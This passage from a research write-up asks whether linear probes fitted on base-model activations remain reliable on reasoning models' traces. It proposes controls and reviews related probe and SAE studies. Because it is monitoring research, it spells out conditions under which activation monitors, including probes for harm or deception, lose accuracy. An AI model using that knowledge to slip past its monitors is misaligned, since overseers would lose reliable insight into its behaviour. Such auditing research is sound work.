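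In Table 2, the text effect is −0.2, the model effect is −1.2, and there is again no interaction. Fitting the probe on better base-model text would not help in this case, so the auditor needs a new probe for each release or a linear map like Duan's.

The third and most awkward result would be a probe that fails mainly when the weights and the text change together. Suppose the fixed probe scored 2.0 on short text in the base model, 1.9 on short text in the reasoning model, 1.8 on traces in the base model and 0.6 on traces in the reasoning model. Changing only the weights lowers the score by 0.1 and changing only the text lowers it by 0.2, so separate tests of each change would look reassuring. In real use, where both change, the score drops by 1.4, and 1.1 of that drop comes from the interaction. The existing evidence that probes still work on short prompts after distillation cannot rule this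 out.

### Controls for the text effect

A reasoning trace is longer than a request, has its own style and discusses the request in detail. A text effect of −1.3 could come from any of these. Extra versions of the text, run through both models, can separate them:

- **Filler of equal length.** The auditor puts the request in front of a run of dots, or of neutral prose, as long as the real trace. The loss relative to the bare request comes from length. Dots are strange input for any model, so prose is the safer choice if there is only time for one.
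- **An unrelated trace.** The request is followed by a trace about some other problem, cut to the same length. Any loss beyond that from filler comes from the style of reasoning text, and the remaining difference from the real trace comes from what the trace says about the request.
- **Shuffled sentences.** This keeps the words and the length but destroys the order. If the probe scores the same, it probably depends on vocabulary. If it does better on the shuffled version, the earlier sentences were changing how the model read the later ones, as in the conversations where truth probes reversed.
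- **Truncation.** The auditor scores the first 100, 500 and 2,000 tokens of each trace. A gradual fall suggests dilution or drift, and a sudden one suggests something particular in the text at that point.

A single word at the start of a trace can affect hundreds of tokens, so the opening needs its own check. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) measures this effect as the share of each activation's nearest neighbours at layer 24 that come from reasoning traces. In mathematical responses, the share is 100% at the first word of a paragraph that opens with "Okay" and still 77% after 255 tokens, compared with 57% to 61% after random paragraph starts. In web text, the same word has only a brief effect. An auditor could replace the opening words of each trace and see whether the text effect changes.

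The labels need checking too, because the ceiling set by a refitted probe can be misleading. The probes in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) separated deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100% balanced accuracy, and a test with shuffled labels put the odds of that happening by chance below 1 in 5,000. But task format explained all of the separation, and the model reasoned in much the same way on all three kinds of task. A shuffled-label test can show that a probe has found a real pattern, but not that the pattern is the intended one, so harmful and harmless traces should share a format before anyone refits a probe on them.

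### The base model never wrote the trace

One objection is that the base model would not have generated the trace itself, so its activations might reflect the unusual input instead of its normal processing of the concept.

A base model can predict most of the tokens in a trace written by its zero-RL version. In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) took 50 traces that a zero-RL version of Qwen2.5-32B had written for mathematics problems and fed them to the base model one token at a time. The base model's most likely next token matched the trace in 95.2% of positions. The figure was 96.0% for the 7B pair and 95.6% for the 14B pair.

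These traces came from greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most likely token, which makes the text easier to predict than sampled text. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used sampled answers to competition problems and compared the base and RL models' full probabilities for the next token. For the same family of zero-RL models, the difference was close to zero in more than 98% of positions. For a model trained with DAPO, a less restrained form of reinforcement learning, the share was above 83%. The DAPO model solved 44.8% of the problems, compared with 25.5% for the zero-RL model and 8.2% for the base model. Even where base and RL models disagree, the gap tends to be small. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the RL model's preferred token is, on average, second in the base model's ranking.

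The objection is stronger for models that learned from someone else's traces. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), the base model ranked about 15 tokens differently from an RL model on each of two example queries. The base model and its fine-tuned version ranked 390 tokens differently on a reasoning query and 158 on an ordinary one. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) found a similar divide in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. Steering base models along a few learned directions, at the points where the reasoning model disagreed, closed about 76% of the accuracy gap to RL-trained models but only 11% of the gap to distilled ones. The distilled models may have acquired ways of reasoning that the base models lack, or the learned directions may have been poor in those cases.

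As Lee and Kondor's proof shows, a high token match doesn't mean that the two models' activations agree. It only makes the trace a reasonable input for the base model, so the four cells are still needed to measure the model effect.

Letting each model write its own trace is worse, because a difference between them in the probe's scores could then come from the texts instead of the weights. Models with nearly the same next-token probabilities can write texts that end quite differently. Meng and colleagues let the base model write answers but swapped in the RL model's choice wherever the two disagreed strongly. Changing about 38 tokens per answer, under 4% of the text, raised accuracy from 8% to the RL model's 25%. Swapping about 29 tokens the other way lowered the RL model's accuracy to 8%.

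The objection still holds for concepts that describe the model that wrote the trace, such as whether it is lying or about to give up. The base model only reads the trace, so a probe that finds no deception in the base model's activations may be working correctly. The four-cell test suits concepts that an annotator could label from the text alone, such as whether a request is harmful or a line of arithmetic is wrong, because both models can read these. For the other concepts, an auditor could also have the base model write some texts and run those through both models, to see whether each model's activations carry more information about its own writing.

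### Swapped traces in Qwen2.5-7B

In the closest experiment, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) fed one model's traces to another (*Reasoning as State Transition*). They studied seven models from the Qwen2.5-7B family, including the base model, the ordinary instruct model, two distilled reasoning models and a zero-RL model. Their probes read the last token at the final layer and predict the right answer to a problem, such as which of five people lives in the first house of a logic puzzle.

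They first probed every model on the bare problem. On the logic puzzles, probe accuracy was only 1.6 to 5.3 percentage points higher for the best post-trained model than for the base model, while accuracy in written answers improved by 13 to 33 points. On competition mathematics, probe accuracy rose by 11 to 12 points and written accuracy by about 50. Post-training evidently did little to improve what the models had worked out before they started writing.

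The reasoning then changed the activations a great deal. For the same problem, the probability a probe assigned to the right answer before the reasoning was only weakly correlated with the probability it assigned afterward, with linear correlations of at most 0.32. The probes did not always improve. On a deduction task where they were nearly perfect from the start, they got worse as the trace went on, particularly in the strongest reasoning models.

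To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues gave the instruct model traces from three writers: the base model, the instruct model itself and a distilled reasoning model. The instruct model's probe accuracy followed the writer. With the distilled model's trace, its accuracy looked more like the distilled model's than like its own accuracy on its own traces. They ran three of the controls an auditor would want:

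- a row of dots as long as the instruct model's own trace
- the problem statement repeated up to five times
- a trace for an unrelated decryption task, cut to the same length

None of these helped. In a further test, traces from the full DeepSeek-R1 improved the base model's representations, even though the base model had no reasoning training.

This is good evidence that the text largely determines what a model's activations contain at the end of a trace. It is weaker evidence about old probes, because Zhang and colleagues refitted the probe in every condition. They measured the ceilings in the four-cell design but not the fixed probe. The traces may also state the answer outright, which could be enough to explain why accuracy depended on which model wrote the trace. Results could differ for a concept that the trace never states.

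The set-up also limits what we can conclude about long traces. Zhang and colleagues cut every input at 5,120 tokens, about the length of an average QwQ-32B trace. They read only the final layer, and their probe is slightly more than linear because they also train some special tokens and a small change to the model's input layer. They included a zero-RL model in the first comparison but left it out of the swap. They report the swap only as curves, so it's hard to estimate how much the weights matter.

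### A backtracking direction in Llama-3.1-8B

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) used the same traces to compute a direction for backtracking in each model. They collected 300 traces from DeepSeek-AI's distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B, and GPT-4o marked where the model backtracks, meaning that it drops one line of reasoning to try another. They then ran the traces through both the distilled model and the original base model. To get each model's direction, they averaged its layer-10 activations from 13 to 8 tokens before each backtrack, which is usually the start of the preceding sentence, and subtracted the average over all the traces.

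The two resulting directions had a cosine of about 0.74, or an angle of 42°. Because the text was the same, this angle comes from the difference between the models' weights. Tsatsos found 35° for harmful requests in the same pair of models on short prompts. The larger angle doesn't show that distillation rotates directions more on traces, because the concept and layer differ and Ward and colleagues did not mention correcting for giant coordinates.

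Adding the base model's direction to the distilled model's activations made the distilled model backtrack more, about as strongly as adding its own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that distillation repurposed a representation the base model already had.

The base model's direction was a poor probe. In case studies on the distilled model's traces, the scores were positive through much of the text, whether or not the model was about to backtrack, and some backtracks came without a high score. Liu and Sreedhar found the reverse for cognitive biases in a distilled model of the same size, where a probe could still detect the concept but steering had no effect. An auditor shouldn't treat successful steering as evidence that a direction can be used for monitoring.

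Ward and colleagues didn't report an AUROC, a refitted probe or the base direction's scores in the base model. Without these, we can't tell whether the failure comes from the change of model or whether the direction is just as bad at detecting backtracking in the base model. The second explanation is plausible, as they suspect that backtracking depends on several directions together.

### A fixed probe on numbered steps

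Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, tested a base model's probes on a reasoning model's traces. They told three versions of Llama-3.1-8B (base, instruct and distilled) to number their steps on school mathematics problems, then fitted linear probes on the token before each step marker to identify which step came next. The base model's probes, applied unchanged to the distilled model's traces, were right 82% to 99% of the time on average across layers.

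These accuracies are less impressive than they look because each probe makes a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether step 3 comes next. If step 3 comes next for a sixth of the tokens, a probe that always predicts no is right 83% of the time. Each model also generated its own traces, so a difference between the models could come from the weights or the text. Step number is also a much simpler concept than harm or deception.

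Their other probe shows how much a change in text can hurt a probe when the weights stay the same. It predicted whether the instruct model's final answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.87 on the problems it was made for, 0.73 on harder mathematics and 0.64 on general-knowledge questions. When the instruct model solved the original kind of problem without a required format, the AUROC fell to 0.60. This change in layout removed more than three quarters of the probe's separation, measured in d'. The step probes coped much better with the same change, with accuracies of 83% to 93% at the best layer, so the size of a text effect depends heavily on the concept.

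### A precedent from sparse autoencoders

The same question of whether the model or the text matters more applies to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained four SAEs on Qwen1.5-0.5B, one for each combination of model (base or chat) and text (web text or chat conversations). They then tested how well each SAE could reconstruct the chat model's refusal direction, which is the difference between that model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions.

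The dictionary trained on the base model with chat text did better than the one trained on the chat model with web text. The choice of text mattered more than the choice of model, even though the direction came from the chat model. Within the chat model, it took more than 32 features from the web-text dictionary to do better than a single feature from the chat-text one. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are so rare in web text that a dictionary trained on it doesn't learn a feature for them.

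A probe fitted on short requests might miss what matters in a trace for a similar reason, and the result supports fitting on base-model text that resembles the target. But the study covers only one very small model, with one dictionary per cell, and chat training may change a model less than distillation on hundreds of thousands of reasoning traces does. A dictionary also has to cover everything in its training text with a limited number of features, while a probe detects a single labelled concept.

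### Models for a full test

The models needed for a full test are public. Qwen2.5-32B has both a zero-RL successor, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, and a distilled one, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. An auditor could collect traces from both successors for the same requests and run every trace through all three models. The base model's scores would show how much harder the distilled model's style is for the probe than the zero-RL model's plainer text. Comparing the three models' scores on the same traces would show how each kind of training affects the probe's scores.

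The RL model should be one that training has clearly changed, which rules out the checkpoints in Tsatsos's preliminary run. A DAPO model or DeepSeek-R1-Zero would be a harder test. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's base model is also public, but the model is so large that its activations would take much more storage.
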